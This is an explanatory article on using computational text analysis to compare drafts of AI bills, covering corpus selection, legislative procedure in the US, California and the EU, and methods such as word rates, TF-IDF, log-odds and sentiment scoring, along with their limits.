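# Computational text analysis of AI bills: what changes between drafts show about policy priorities

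## How AI bills change on the way to becoming law, and what researchers hope to read in the changes

Computational text analysis uses software to measure features of documents, such as how often certain words occur or how closely two documents resemble each other. Political scientists have used it on speeches, party manifestos and press releases since the early 2000s. More recently, they and others have applied it to legislation about artificial intelligence, partly because so many AI bills exist. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2026) assembled a *corpus*, a set of texts chosen for analysis, for *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*, a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It contains 1,804 bills on AI and automated decision systems that US lawmakers introduced in Congress and the states between 2023 and April 2025. The researchers selected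 the bills by keyword, and roughly 30 percent were about setting up task forces.

Many AI bills exist in several versions, and researchers hope to detect shifts in legislators' priorities by measuring how much text each version gives to each subject. Suppose a bill starts with ten pages on algorithmic discrimination and two on help for startups, and ends with four on discrimination and nine on startups. A reader might conclude that the legislators came to care less about discrimination and more about startups.

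Sources written for people who work with bills differ on what comparing versions can show. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, built a tool that scores AI policies on five goals, including national security and civil rights. They expect legislators to use it to see quickly whether a bill emphasizes, say, consumer protection or export controls, and compliance officers to run successive versions of a bill through it. Loyola University Chicago's law library guide, *Legislative History*, goes further, advising that comparing versions "might help you determine legislative intent". *Federal Legislative History* (2025), a Congressional Research Service guide for congressional staff, says only that researchers can compare texts to find out at what stage revisions happened. It is easy to mistake this kind of finding for evidence of intent.

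### Where the rewriting happens

In the US Congress, a bill starts as the text that a member introduces. A committee may then hold hearings and a markup, the meeting where members propose changes. If the committee sends the bill to the full chamber, the Government Publishing Office prints the text "as reported". It prints an "engrossed" text when the chamber passes the bill and an "enrolled" text when both chambers have passed identical wording. Each of these dated texts is a *draft*, or version. For example, an AI whistleblower bill as introduced is one draft, and the same bill as reported by the committee is another.

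The labels on these drafts don't reliably show how much the text has changed. *Congressional Bills*, a collection in the Publishing Office's public database GovInfo, has about fifty version types, one of which exists mainly to add the names of new cosponsors. An "amendment in the nature of a substitute", by contrast, strikes out everything after the bill's opening formula and inserts a new text, sometimes a wholly different one. When the two chambers pass different texts, they either send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to write a common version. The committee's report usually comes with a joint explanatory statement, which may explain why the committee chose some provisions over others.

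Many of the changes made to bills are never published. Most bills get no further than the committee stage, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so they have one published text and nothing to compare it with. Subcommittees often debate and amend bills at length without publishing a transcript. Changes to AI legislation are also harder to trace because Congress has mostly legislated on AI inside other bills. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025), in *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, looked at 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 and found that the majority came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual defense policy bills. Tracing how one of these provisions changed means following a few pages through the drafts of a very long bill that is mostly about other things.

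State legislatures follow a similar path with more rounds of amendment. According to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*, a California bill goes to a policy committee for its subject and, if it costs money, to a fiscal committee. Either can amend it. The other house then repeats the process. If it changes the text, the first house must agree to the changes or send the bill to a joint committee of three senators and three Assembly members. The governor then signs the bill, vetoes it, or lets it become law unsigned.

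SB 53, California's law on the most powerful ("frontier") AI models, changed its main subject on the way to becoming law. The state Senate passed it 37–0, and it reached the Assembly in late May 2025. *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)* (Bennett, 2025), written for an Assembly committee hearing that July, gave the bill's subject as "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". CalCompute is a planned public cloud platform for AI research. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a bill-tracking page, lists four amended Assembly texts between July 8 and September 5. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the last one began with requirements the Senate had not voted on, which made large developers publish safety frameworks, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state. The analysis still covered whistleblowers and CalCompute, but further down. The Senate then had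 to vote again on whether to accept the amended bill.

The European Union's procedure produces fewer public drafts than Congress's, but they are easier to compare. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The Council, where the member governments sit, and the elected European Parliament each prepare amendments to it. According to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, the Council often agrees on a "general approach", a political position that shows Parliament where the governments are heading before Parliament adopts its own position. Because both sets of amendments start from the Commission's text, an analyst can usually attribute a difference to one institution, which is harder in Congress.

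After that, the drafting mostly happens out of public view, in *trilogue*, where Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate a final text behind closed doors. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counted 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The negotiators constantly revise a "four-column" document, with a column for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. Each institution must still formally approve the result, but an amendment at that point would reopen the deal. Researchers can therefore normally compare only the institutions' starting positions with the final text, as they have done with the EU AI Act, which passed through all these stages between April 2021 and June 2024.

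### Four claims of rising strength

Someone comparing the version of SB 53 that the Senate passed in spring with the September 5 version could make four claims, from weakest to strongest: the text changed, its emphasis on different subjects changed, the priorities behind it changed, or the differences reveal what lawmakers intended. Each stronger claim needs additional evidence.

Showing that *the text changed* takes only two reliable copies and a careful comparison. A legal reader still has to separate changes to *operative provisions*, which have legal effect, from changes to recitals, findings and statements of purpose. A duty on AI developers to report critical safety incidents is operative, while a preamble about the great promise of AI is not. If a new draft adds a page of findings and drops one operative sentence, the dropped sentence may well be the change that matters.

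*Attention* is how much of a text or agenda is given to a subject, whatever position is taken on it. A clause that bans police use of facial recognition and a clause that permits it give the subject about the same attention. The simplest measure is a share of words:

$$A_s(d) = \frac{n_s(d)}{N(d)}$$

where $n_s(d)$ is the number of words about subject $s$ in draft $d$, and $N(d)$ is the number of words in the whole draft. The claim that attention changed is the claim that $A_s$ differs between two drafts. To support it, a researcher needs a rule for deciding which words are "about" a subject and some check that the rule agrees with a competent reader.

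A topic's share of a bill's words can mislead even when the count is perfect. If a 10,000-word AI bill has 1,000 words on safety testing, testing's share is 10 percent. If the next draft keeps the whole text and adds 10,000 words on research grants, that share drops to 5 percent, even though no developer's duties have changed.

A *policy priority* is how much a lawmaker or institution cares about a goal relative to other goals, shown by what it will give up for it. A legislature that keeps an audit requirement for AI companies after a large employer threatens to leave the state has shown a priority, though the bill's text may not have changed. Evidence of a priority therefore has to include a sacrifice or choice, such as votes on rival amendments, a concession in exchange for a clause, or the money and penalties behind a duty. The experts whom Carvão and colleagues interviewed similarly warned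 that statutory language alone gives an incomplete picture of a policy's effects, which also depend on funding and enforcement. One wanted every scoring rubric to include a line for enforcement.

SB 53 shows why it is risky to infer priorities from how much attention a topic gets in a bill. The dangers of frontier AI got far more attention in the September 2025 text than in the May text. But the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already gotten a more demanding AI safety bill through the Legislature in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it. In June 2025 a working group that Newsom had convened published its recommendations on frontier AI, and Wiener expanded SB 53 the next month. Most likely, his priorities hadn't changed and he had come to think a stronger bill could pass, but a reader couldn't learn this from the two texts alone.

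Some researchers learn more about policy priorities by also looking at who supports which bills. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, an interview with people who study AI bills, one researcher describes sorting bills by whether they were oriented toward consumer protection. Democrats were more interested in adopting the consumer-protection bills, while the other bills showed no clear party trend. The conclusion about the parties came from their behavior, since the wording was used only to sort the bills.

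The most ambitious claim concerns *legislative intent*, the purpose attributed to the legislature, or to the lawmakers who wrote or voted for a text. A court deciding whether SB 53 covers a company that only adapts someone else's model would be asking about intent. Most of the evidence for it is outside the drafts. The Congressional Research Service points to committee reports, which often describe a bill's purpose, as well as floor statements and sponsors' remarks when introducing a bill. In California, an analysis for each hearing explains the bill's intended effect and typically lists supporters and opponents. Even with this evidence, it can be unclear whose purpose is in question. The California Legislature has 120 members, and its floor analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups as the bill's source.

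These claims all involve *risk framing*, meaning which harms a text presents as the problem, who suffers them, what causes them, and what remedy it proposes. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes an Illinois law on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law targets large-scale harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or commit a cyberattack, and its remedy is reporting. A bill banning hiring software that rejects applicants because of their names differs in victim, cause and remedy. A program that only counted the word "harm" might score the two texts the same.

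Framing can also change between drafts of a single law. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) compares the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act with the final draft to trace how the EU understood AI risk, and treats the proposal as a record of thinking from before ChatGPT. When the technology changes between two drafts, lawmakers who add new language about risk may be applying old concerns to new facts.

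### Validity, and the kinds of method

A number is evidence for any of these claims only if the measure behind it is *valid*, meaning that it captures what it is said to measure. Counting the word "risk" in the EU AI Act would be an invalid measure of alarm about AI, because "high-risk AI system" is the Act's name for a legal category and appears wherever the Act deals with that category, including where it grants exemptions.

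*Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013), a guide to automated analysis for political scientists, is the usual starting point on this problem. It rests on four principles. Every quantitative model of language is wrong, but some are useful, so a model should be judged by how well it does a particular job, even if it represents writing crudely. Software helps human readers but does not replace them. No single method is best for every task. Most importantly, researchers must validate a method for each new use, because one that worked on one set of documents may fail on the next.

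Researchers validate software that sorts texts into predefined categories by checking its answers against careful human coding. Methods that come up with their own categories have no predefined answers to check against, so Grimmer and Stewart ask for several kinds of evidence together, including whether the categories make sense to people who know the subject. Comparing drafts requires stricter validation, because success at identifying a bill's subject is almost no evidence that a program can detect changes in its wording. A program might identify the main subject of all 1,804 AI bills correctly and still miss an amendment that turns "developers shall test" into "developers may test".

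The crudeness is easiest to see in the *bag of words*, which records how often each word occurs in a text but ignores word order. It represents "AI developers must notify regulators, not users" and "AI developers must notify users, not regulators" identically. Ignoring word order matters surprisingly little for finding out what a long bill is about, but it can make it impossible to tell who owes what to whom.

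The simplest methods count words or score tone from lists of positive and negative terms. Topic models find groups of words that tend to occur together and describe each bill as a mixture of them. Word-by-word comparison lines up two drafts and marks insertions and deletions, and text-reuse methods search for the same passages in other bills or in lobbyists' papers. In clause-by-clause coding, people or programs assign provisions to categories under written rules. Embeddings turn passages into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages of similar meaning, and large language models can read a provision and answer questions about it. Gilardi and Wueest, political scientists at the University of Zurich, observe that much of this speeds up work researchers have done by hand for decades, such as sorting texts into policy areas, and that some of it can also find patterns nobody had thought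 to look for.

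## Choosing the bills and the versions to compare

The findings of a text analysis depend heavily on which bills researchers include and which version of each they use. Pham and colleagues published the search terms, cutoffs and exclusions they used to select their 1,804 bills, so readers can work out how most of those choices affected the sample.

### From search terms to 1,804 bills

Pham and colleagues took bills from Open States, a database of bill texts and histories from Congress and the state legislatures, which the company Plural Policy compiles. They searched bills from January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, to mid-April 2025 for about fifty terms, such as "machine learning", "facial recog" and "deep fake". They didn't search for "AI" alone, because "ai" is also a Hawaiian word, "AI/AN" is short for American Indian and Alaska Native, and some bills label their paragraphs AA,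 AB and so on. They added "Information Technology Act" because the search had missed some AI bills they already knew about, such as Utah's SB 131. This caught those bills, but it's unclear how many less familiar ones the search missed.

Any bill that included "artificial intelligence" or a phrase like "automated decision", even once, went into the sample. A bill with only other terms on the list needed at least four matches, or a high density of them:

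$$\log\frac{k}{N} \geq -2$$

where $k$ is the number of matches and $N$ is the number of words. If the logarithm is base ten, this means at least one match per hundred words. The aim was to keep out bills that mention the technology in passing, such as Arizona's HB 2889, a bill on pornography that mentions facial recognition once.

But these rules don't filter out bills that mention "artificial intelligence" only in passing. The sample includes a Texas resolution congratulating a high school team on winning an agricultural issues contest, and a Virginia bill requiring emergency departments to have a physician on duty. The Virginia bill's sponsors may not have written anything about AI. The state's bills reprint whole sections of the law they amend, and the section on hospitals already had a passage about patients using digital assistants, which is probably why the bill was included.

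Pham and colleagues then removed about 89 bills with "budget", "fiscal" or "appropriation" in the title, because such bills cover many subjects. This probably also removed the annual defense policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, whose full title includes "Fiscal Year". They also left out Puerto Rico's bills, which are mostly in Spanish, because their software handled only English. Puerto Rico has more than twenty AI bills, on subjects such as AI in schools and a government AI officer. The remaining set contained 240 federal bills and 1,564 from the states and Washington, D.C.

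The last step shortened the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words, many of which mention AI in only a few places. The program kept the first 1,000 characters of each bill, plus the 1,000 characters before and the 2,000 after every search term. On average, 23 percent of the words in these bills remained.

Trimming is a reasonable way to find out what a long bill has to do with AI, but it distorts measures of attention to AI. Suppose a 20,000-word privacy bill has 800 words on AI, or 4 percent of its text. If a program cuts the bill to 23 percent of its length and keeps all the AI passages, AI's share rises to about 17 percent.

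The 5,000-word cutoff would cause worse problems in a comparison of drafts. The program keeps all of a 4,900-word draft. If an amendment adds 200 words on penalties, the next draft exceeds the limit, so the program keeps only the text near search terms and may drop the new penalties. This would make it look as if legislators had removed much of the bill, when they had strengthened it by adding penalties.

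### One text per bill

Pham and colleagues analyzed only the latest version of each bill, so their corpus can't be used to study how drafts change. Their charts of themes by year compare 2023 bills with 2024 bills, which are mostly different bills by different sponsors.

Using the latest version also mixes texts from different stages. A bill that died in committee usually appears as its sponsor wrote it, while a law appears as both chambers passed it. Bills still under consideration in April 2025 appear as they stood then. If the sample includes California's SB 53, for instance, it has the text about whistleblowers and the public computing cloud, from before Senator Wiener added the duties on frontier developers in July.

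The *U.S. State AI Policy Tracker*, from the University of Denver's Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data, draws on the same Plural Policy data, which has no standard label across states for a bill's stage. Researchers studying drafts from this source must work out the stages from each bill's history.

Researchers need to record exactly which text they read so that others can repeat the comparison, because legislative websites add new versions and a search for the same bill can return a different text a month later. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which compares North Carolina's AI policy documents with those of other states, is a good model. It lists each bill's number, session, edition and retrieval date. The entry for North Carolina's H 934, for example, is edition 2, retrieved on May 16, 2026, and "edition 0" means the draft before filing. The *CNTR AISLE Framework V1* (2025),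 from Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, similarly gives a dated version for each model bill on its list, a smaller set of texts that the researchers assessed in detail.

### AGORA and the defense acts

Dropping omnibus bills makes sense in a study of themes, but it is a bad choice for anyone studying what Congress has enacted. Staff at AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, instead divide a long law into its AI-related sections or titles and store each as a separate document (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology built the database with researchers at Purdue University.

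A person decides which texts to include, instead of relying on a list of search terms. A text must "directly and substantively" address AI, so passing mentions and congressional findings don't count. A law on self-driving cars or synthetic media can qualify without using the words "artificial intelligence". The Civil Rights Act of 1964 doesn't qualify, even though courts may apply it to a biased algorithm. A regulation explaining how the act applies to AI would qualify. These rules would exclude the Texas resolution. Applying them takes judgment, usually that of one screener.

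The 147 AI-related laws that Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam studied are AGORA documents of this kind, so many of them are only sections of laws. Of these, 111, or about three-quarters, came from defense authorization acts, and the other 36 came from 19 other laws. Five defense authorization acts became law between January 2020 and March 2025, so the 147 documents come from about two dozen statutes. A correct count of provisions could therefore be about six times as large as a correct count of laws.

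Some of the documents have little to do with AI. One, from the 2025 defense act, orders an evaluation of security products for the Defense Department's mobile devices. Another lets the military fund classes for high school cadets in a dozen named subjects, including artificial intelligence. A stricter screener would count fewer documents. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam also found that most of the documents commission studies, support research or convene people, and that very few impose performance requirements on AI systems. That finding probably reflects defense legislation as much as Congress's views on AI, since defense acts routinely order the Pentagon to study things and report back.

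AGORA often lacks the earlier versions of a section because its staff gave priority to adopted policies over proposed ones. A researcher then has to find the matching passage in the House and Senate bills, where its number and heading may differ. AGORA's annotators also label documents by their operative text alone. This suits a study of legal duties, but a study of risk framing also needs the findings, where lawmakers often describe the danger they have in mind.

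### Why the counts disagree

Counts of federal AI bills differ. In the Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Heonuk Ha describes a set of 204, while a count for the 118th Congress alone came to 365. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) found 558 over a longer period while building a dataset to test whether language models can predict the fate of policies.

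| Count | Period | AI bills | Rule for including a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha, in the Niskanen Center interview | 2021–2024 | 204 | Meets policy criteria adapted from the Brennan Center for Justice |
| Count of the 118th Congress | 2023–2024 | 365 | Related to AI |
| Pham and colleagues | January 2023 to mid-April 2025 | 240 | Latest text passes the search-term rules |
| Le and colleagues | 2015–2026 | 558 | Title matches AI terms |

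The 204 bills come from two Congresses and the 365 from only the second, so the selection rules must differ a lot. Ha selected bills based on what they would do, such as limit uses of AI, require evaluations or direct an agency to study the technology. A bill that only mentions AI would not qualify. Ha also analyzed summaries of 50 to 100 words instead of full texts. Summaries that short are enough to tell what a bill is about but not to detect most amendments.

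The gap between 365 and 240 is harder to explain. Pham and colleagues cover the whole 118th Congress and more than three months of the next one, and they include any bill that mentions artificial intelligence even once. They excluded budget bills, but that removed only about 89 bills across all the legislatures, too few to explain a gap of at least 125. The larger count may be based on a broader definition of an AI-related bill, or Open States may lack the texts of some federal bills.

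Le and colleagues matched titles across 82,967 bills. This method misses AI provisions inside bills on other subjects, but it avoids false hits like the Virginia hospital bill. Splicing these series together would not reliably measure growth, since a jump from one to the next could come entirely from the change in selection rule.

Counts for individual states also vary. The Center for Analytics and Innovation with Data finds 252 bills in New York whose main subject is AI, and 158 each in California and Massachusetts. Pham and colleagues found only 176, 112 and 119, despite using a broader definition. The center's tracker covers every available legislative session, which probably explains much of the difference. Its makers also checked their search patterns against about 650 hand-coded bills and dropped 36 patterns that were too generic, including "bias", "token" and "temperature". *Artificial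 Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a dissertation covering 2017 to 2025, uses just over 600 state bills, well under half of what Pham and colleagues collected for little more than two years.

### Introduced bills and enacted ones

Only four of the 365 AI bills in the 118th Congress passed, and only 14 of the 558 that Le and colleagues found. AGORA's 147 documents make Congress look more active on AI, mainly because they include provisions from larger bills. Even the National AI Initiative Act, which set up the federal AI research program, passed as part of a defense act, according to Government Technology.

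A corpus of introduced bills mostly records what individual sponsors wanted, or what they wanted voters to see them propose. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and one enthusiastic member can file several. An enacted text is better evidence of what a majority would accept, though it may also include provisions that most members never read. The choice between introduced and enacted bills depends on whose priorities the study is meant to measure.

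From 2019 to 2024, state legislatures also enacted relatively few AI bills, according to a report from Virginia Commonwealth University. Most of the enacted bills regulated public or private uses of AI, set up study commissions or updated education and workforce programs. A bill's failure is weak evidence that legislators opposed what it proposed. Government Technology explains that members of Congress introduce so many bills that some never come up again, and that party leaders may not push a bill they don't expect to pass.

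Dead bills often come back the next session under a new number, and databases then treat them as new bills. A program that compares only drafts with the same bill number will miss the connection, so anyone studying how a proposal evolved should link the old bill to the new one. For Senator Wiener's AI safety legislation, the most informative comparison is probably between SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and the final text of SB 53.

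### Getting usable text

Even when every version is public, the files can be hard to use. Congress and several states, including California, Washington and Texas, publish bills in structured formats such as XML, which tag the parts of a document. Elsewhere a bill may exist only as a PDF, and software that extracts the text can mix line numbers and page headers into the bill's language. It can also lose colored type and strikethrough, so that deleted words appear to still be in the bill.

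Bills mark changes inconsistently. Some markings show how a bill would change existing law, and others show how it differs from its own previous version. Pham and colleagues point out that California's SB 1047 marks only changes between versions, while the state's SB 354 marks both kinds of change. A program that reads every struck-out phrase as a cut from the last draft would mistake a proposed repeal of existing law for a provision dropped from the bill. Pham and colleagues recommend that all US legislatures use a common file structure and the kind of version-control software programmers use, so that anyone could compare any two drafts.

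EU drafts can lose information when converted to plain text. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is a February 2026 compromise draft of amendments to the AI Act. Bold type marks the Council's additions to the Commission's proposal and strikethrough marks its deletions, while bold underlining marks changes since the Council's previous draft. Plain-text extraction removes this formatting, so the old and new words run together. Some of the resulting errors are obvious, such as "allowsing" and "Iit is therefore".

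In one recital, though, the damage affects the meaning. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer have to register certain AI systems in an EU database, while the Council wanted to keep registration but simplify it. The extracted sentence contains both positions, including the Commission's "should not be required to register", so a program could easily misclassify the Council as agreeing with the Commission. A researcher who has the original formatting can mostly avoid this by rebuilding two clean texts, one without the bold words and one without the struck-out words, and comparing those.

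Researchers have sometimes depended on leaks. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that on January 22, 2024, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi posted the negotiators' 892-page four-column table for the AI Act. Laura Caroli, an adviser in the European Parliament, then shared a 258-page consolidated text. The negotiators had reached their political agreement in early December, so outsiders had to rely on descriptions of the deal for about six weeks. When IAPP staff read the leaked text, they noticed a 36-month wait for obligations on high-risk systems that had attracted little public attention in December.

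A leaked table is still a poor substitute for a full set of drafts. It was unofficial, so researchers should check it against the text in the EU's Official Journal. It also shows the compromise at only one moment and leaves out earlier offers. During the talks, France, Germany and Italy pushed to remove the planned rules on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, and Parliament's officials walked out. The columns show where those rules ended up, but not what each side gave up.

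## Counting words and scoring tone

Once researchers have clean texts, the simplest analysis is to count words. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, counted 173 pieces of legislation in the 116th Congress (2019–2020) that focused on or contained language about AI. Mentions of AI in that Congress's legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports were more than triple those in the previous Congress.

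Small counting rules can matter a lot. When counting remarks, the AI Index treated each event as one mention, however many speakers brought up AI. It also ignored the abbreviation "AI", so it missed members who never said "artificial intelligence" in full. Ignoring the abbreviation would probably miss much more today.

The number of bills that contain a term shows how widely it has spread. The number of times a term occurs within one bill is a rough measure of attention, and researchers use this count to compare drafts.

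### Rates, and the word "risk"

Raw counts mislead when one text is longer than the other. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. By raw counts, "the", "of" and "and" were Republican words, simply because Republicans had spoken more. The usual remedy is a rate per thousand words:

$$r_w(d) = 1000 \times \frac{y_w(d)}{N(d)}$$

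where $y_w(d)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in draft $d$, and $N(d)$ is the number of words in the draft.

In an invented example, draft A of an AI bill has 10,000 words and uses "risk" 100 times, while draft B has 15,000 words and uses it 120 times. The count rises by 20 percent, but the rate falls from 10 to 8 uses per thousand words.

Both figures include the legal label "high-risk AI system", which says little about how worried the drafters are. Suppose 60 of the uses in Draft A and 90 of those in Draft B are inside this label:

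| Uses of "risk" (invented figures) | Draft A (10,000 words) | Draft B (15,000 words) |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | 100 (1.0%) | 120 (0.8%) |
| Inside "high-risk AI system" | 60 (0.6%) | 90 (0.6%) |
| All other uses | 40 (0.4%) | 30 (0.2%) |

The label makes up the same share of both drafts, so the whole decline comes from the other uses of "risk", whose rate halves. Those uses are where a bill would name particular dangers, such as a "risk of serious injury". A reader still has to look at the missing uses, because the drafters may have dropped a danger from the bill, replaced "risk" with "hazard", or cut a repetitive preamble.

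Software can set the label aside by merging it into a single unit before counting, but someone has to write a rule that also finds variants such as "high-risk systems" and "AI systems classified as high-risk". Some cases require judgment. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" to identify the most powerful general-purpose models, but the phrase also describes a danger, so a researcher could reasonably keep it or remove it.

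Renaming a category can also change how often a word appears without changing what the bill requires. If Draft B had called its category "covered system", it would use "risk" 90 fewer times and impose the same duties.

### Finding the words that distinguish two drafts

Counting "risk" makes sense only if the researcher already suspects that "risk" matters. Other methods score every word in a text and rank them. The best known is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives high scores to words that are common in one document and rare in the rest of the corpus:

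$$\text{tf-idf}_w(d) = \frac{y_w(d)}{N(d)} \times \ln\frac{D}{D_w}$$

Here $D$ is the number of documents in the corpus and $D_w$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose "watermark" makes up 0.5 percent of a bill and appears in 18 of 1,800 bills. Its score is 0.005 × ln(100), or about 0.023. "Shall" might make up 2 percent of the same bill, but if every bill contains it, its score is zero because ln(1) is zero. In a corpus of AI bills, "artificial" scores close to zero because nearly every bill contains it.

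TF-IDF is good at showing what sets one bill apart from many others. Carvão and colleagues used it to list the top five keywords for each policy goal their tool scores. But it works poorly when the corpus is just two drafts. Any word that appears in both gets a score of zero, so "risk" would score zero in both drafts even if its rate changed. Only words missing from one draft get a positive score, and these might include a new duty or the month in a new effective date.

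Monroe and colleagues ran into this problem when they treated each party's abortion speeches as one document, and "bankruptcy" came out as one of the most Democratic words. The word had some connection to the abortion debate, since a Democratic senator had proposed amending a bankruptcy bill to stop clinic protesters from escaping fines, but hardly anyone would call it central. A researcher comparing drafts can mostly avoid the problem by calculating $D_w$ from a large set of other bills.

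Monroe and colleagues also tried simpler comparisons. Subtracting one party's rate of using each word from the other's favored very common words, so "to" topped the Democratic list and "the" topped the Republican one. Many researchers delete such words using a "stop list", but this would have removed "her", which matters in a debate about abortion. Stop lists are even worse for bills because some include "must", "may" and "not", so a program that uses such a list can't detect an amendment that turns a duty into an option.

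Dividing one party's rate by the other's has the opposite problem of favoring rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of the informative word "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but for the uninformative "April" they were 7.4 times as high.

The method that Monroe and colleagues recommend, the weighted log-odds ratio, corrects for both faults. It starts by adding some imaginary words to each text, in the proportions in which they occur in a larger body of similar writing. It then compares the odds of the word in the two texts:

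$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y_A+\alpha_w}{N_A+\alpha_0-y_A-\alpha_w} - \ln\frac{y_B+\alpha_w}{N_B+\alpha_0-y_B-\alpha_w}$$

where $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the word's counts in the two drafts, $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the drafts' lengths, $\alpha_w$ is the number of imaginary uses of the word, and $\alpha_0$ is the total number of imaginary words. The last step divides the result by an estimate of its uncertainty:

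$$z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_A+\alpha_w}+\dfrac{1}{y_B+\alpha_w}}}$$

The imaginary words pull every comparison toward "no difference", so showing a difference takes a good deal of real text. If "April" appears three times in one draft and never in another of the same length, the plain ratio is infinite. With one imaginary use added to each draft, $z$ is only about 1.2. By convention, $z$ must be above 1.96 or below −1.96 to count as a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

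In the abortion speeches, dividing by the uncertainty revealed differences familiar to people who know the debate. Republicans talked about the baby and the details of the procedure, while Democrats talked about women and their right to choose.

The formula gives a $z$ of about 1.7 for all uses of "risk" in the invented drafts, with the imaginary words left out for simplicity. This is below the cutoff, so a researcher might conclude that little had changed. Excluding the legal label raises $z$ to about 2.9. How a researcher treats one defined term therefore affects the result more than the choice of statistic does.

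The cutoff is less meaningful for drafts of a bill than for speeches. The formula assumes the two texts were written independently, but a new draft usually copies most of the old one, and copied passages can't differ by chance. This makes the scores too close to zero. But drafters also add words in blocks. One new clause on risk assessments might use "risk" twelve times, and the formula counts this as twelve separate choices, which pushes the word's score too far from zero. Even if the formula's assumptions held, a bill with 2,000 distinct words would have about 100 beyond the cutoff by chance. The scores are best used to choose which words to look up in the drafts.

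### Scoring tone

A *sentiment dictionary* is a list of words that people have labeled positive or negative. To score a text, a program counts the words of each kind, subtracts the negative count from the positive count, and often divides by their sum. A text with six positive words and two negative ones would score (6 − 2) / 8, or 0.5.

Some dictionaries are more elaborate. VADER, which was designed for social media, gives weight to word order and abbreviations as well as individual words. *Meaningful messaging* used it to score 12,031 Facebook posts about COVID-19 by members of Congress. VADER suits Facebook, where politicians write to express feelings. It is less suited to bills, which mostly consist of definitions, duties and penalties in language that drafters try to keep flat.

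General dictionaries also misclassify specialized words. Grimmer and Stewart give the example of company earnings reports, where a dictionary may count "cancer" as negative even though the company sells cancer drugs. Bills have many words like this. "Liability", "violation" and "penalty" look negative but are ordinary parts of a law that protects people. "Benefits" may refer to unemployment insurance and "security" to Social Security. A dictionary may well list "intelligence" as positive, in which case every mention of artificial intelligence raises a bill's score.

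These errors don't cancel out. A bill that lets people sue over discriminatory hiring software has to mention discrimination, injury and damages, while a bill that shields software companies from those lawsuits can talk about protecting innovation and promoting growth. A dictionary would probably score the second bill as more positive. The scores reasonably describe the bills' vocabulary, but they don't show which sponsor thinks better of AI or cares more about the people it affects.

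### Party and tone in 204 federal bills

*When AI Meets AI*, Heonuk Ha's study of AI bills in the 117th and 118th Congresses (2021–2024), combined a sentiment dictionary with a topic model. Ha said in the Niskanen Center interview that 113 of the 204 bills came from the House and 91 from the Senate. Democrats sponsored roughly 70 percent, and California led the states with 30 bills.

The House produced more AI bills than the Senate, but it has 435 voting members to the Senate's 100. The Senate produced about 0.91 bills per seat, more than three times the House's rate of about 0.26. California had 15 percent of the bills and about 10 percent of the seats, so its lead is smaller per seat than in the total count.

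Each party held about half of Congress, so the number of seats can't explain a gap this large between them. Ha's criteria for choosing bills may explain some of it, because they include transparency rules and consumer protection, which Democrats are more likely to propose. But the criteria also include bills that only direct agencies to use or study AI, so the effect may be modest.

The topic model produced five themes: technology and innovation, government operations and content regulation, research and education, data and digital governance, and healthcare and human services. Ha tried different numbers of themes before settling on five, and named each one based on its typical words. Both chambers concentrated on the first two. Democrats leaned toward education and public welfare, and Republicans toward national security, defense and reducing risk.

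To measure tone, Ha scored each bill with a dictionary. A positive score was supposed to mean that the bill presented AI as an opportunity, and a negative score that it emphasized risks, harms or ethical problems. The bills were more positive than negative overall. House bills were more positive than Senate bills, and Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans'. Ha suggests that senators are more cautious because they have longer terms and broader constituencies, and that Democrats may be more positive because many of them represent cities.

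There are simpler explanations. Ha scored short summaries, which may contain only a handful of words from the dictionary. If a summary has three positive words and two negative ones, replacing "promote" with "require" could turn a positive score into a neutral one. Sponsors also probably didn't write the summaries. Ha worked partly from Congress.gov, where the Congressional Research Service writes them in deliberately neutral language. If Ha used those summaries, the scores partly measure how the service's analysts describe different kinds of bills.

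The difference in tone between the parties may also come from the subjects of their bills. A summary of a defense bill is likely to mention threats, attacks and adversaries, while a summary of an education bill is likely to mention support and opportunity. If Republicans write more defense bills, their average tone will be more negative even if both parties write about defense in the same way. Comparing the parties within each theme would test this, although with 204 bills and five themes, some groups would be small. Monroe and colleagues compared the parties' speeches on one topic at a time partly for this reason.

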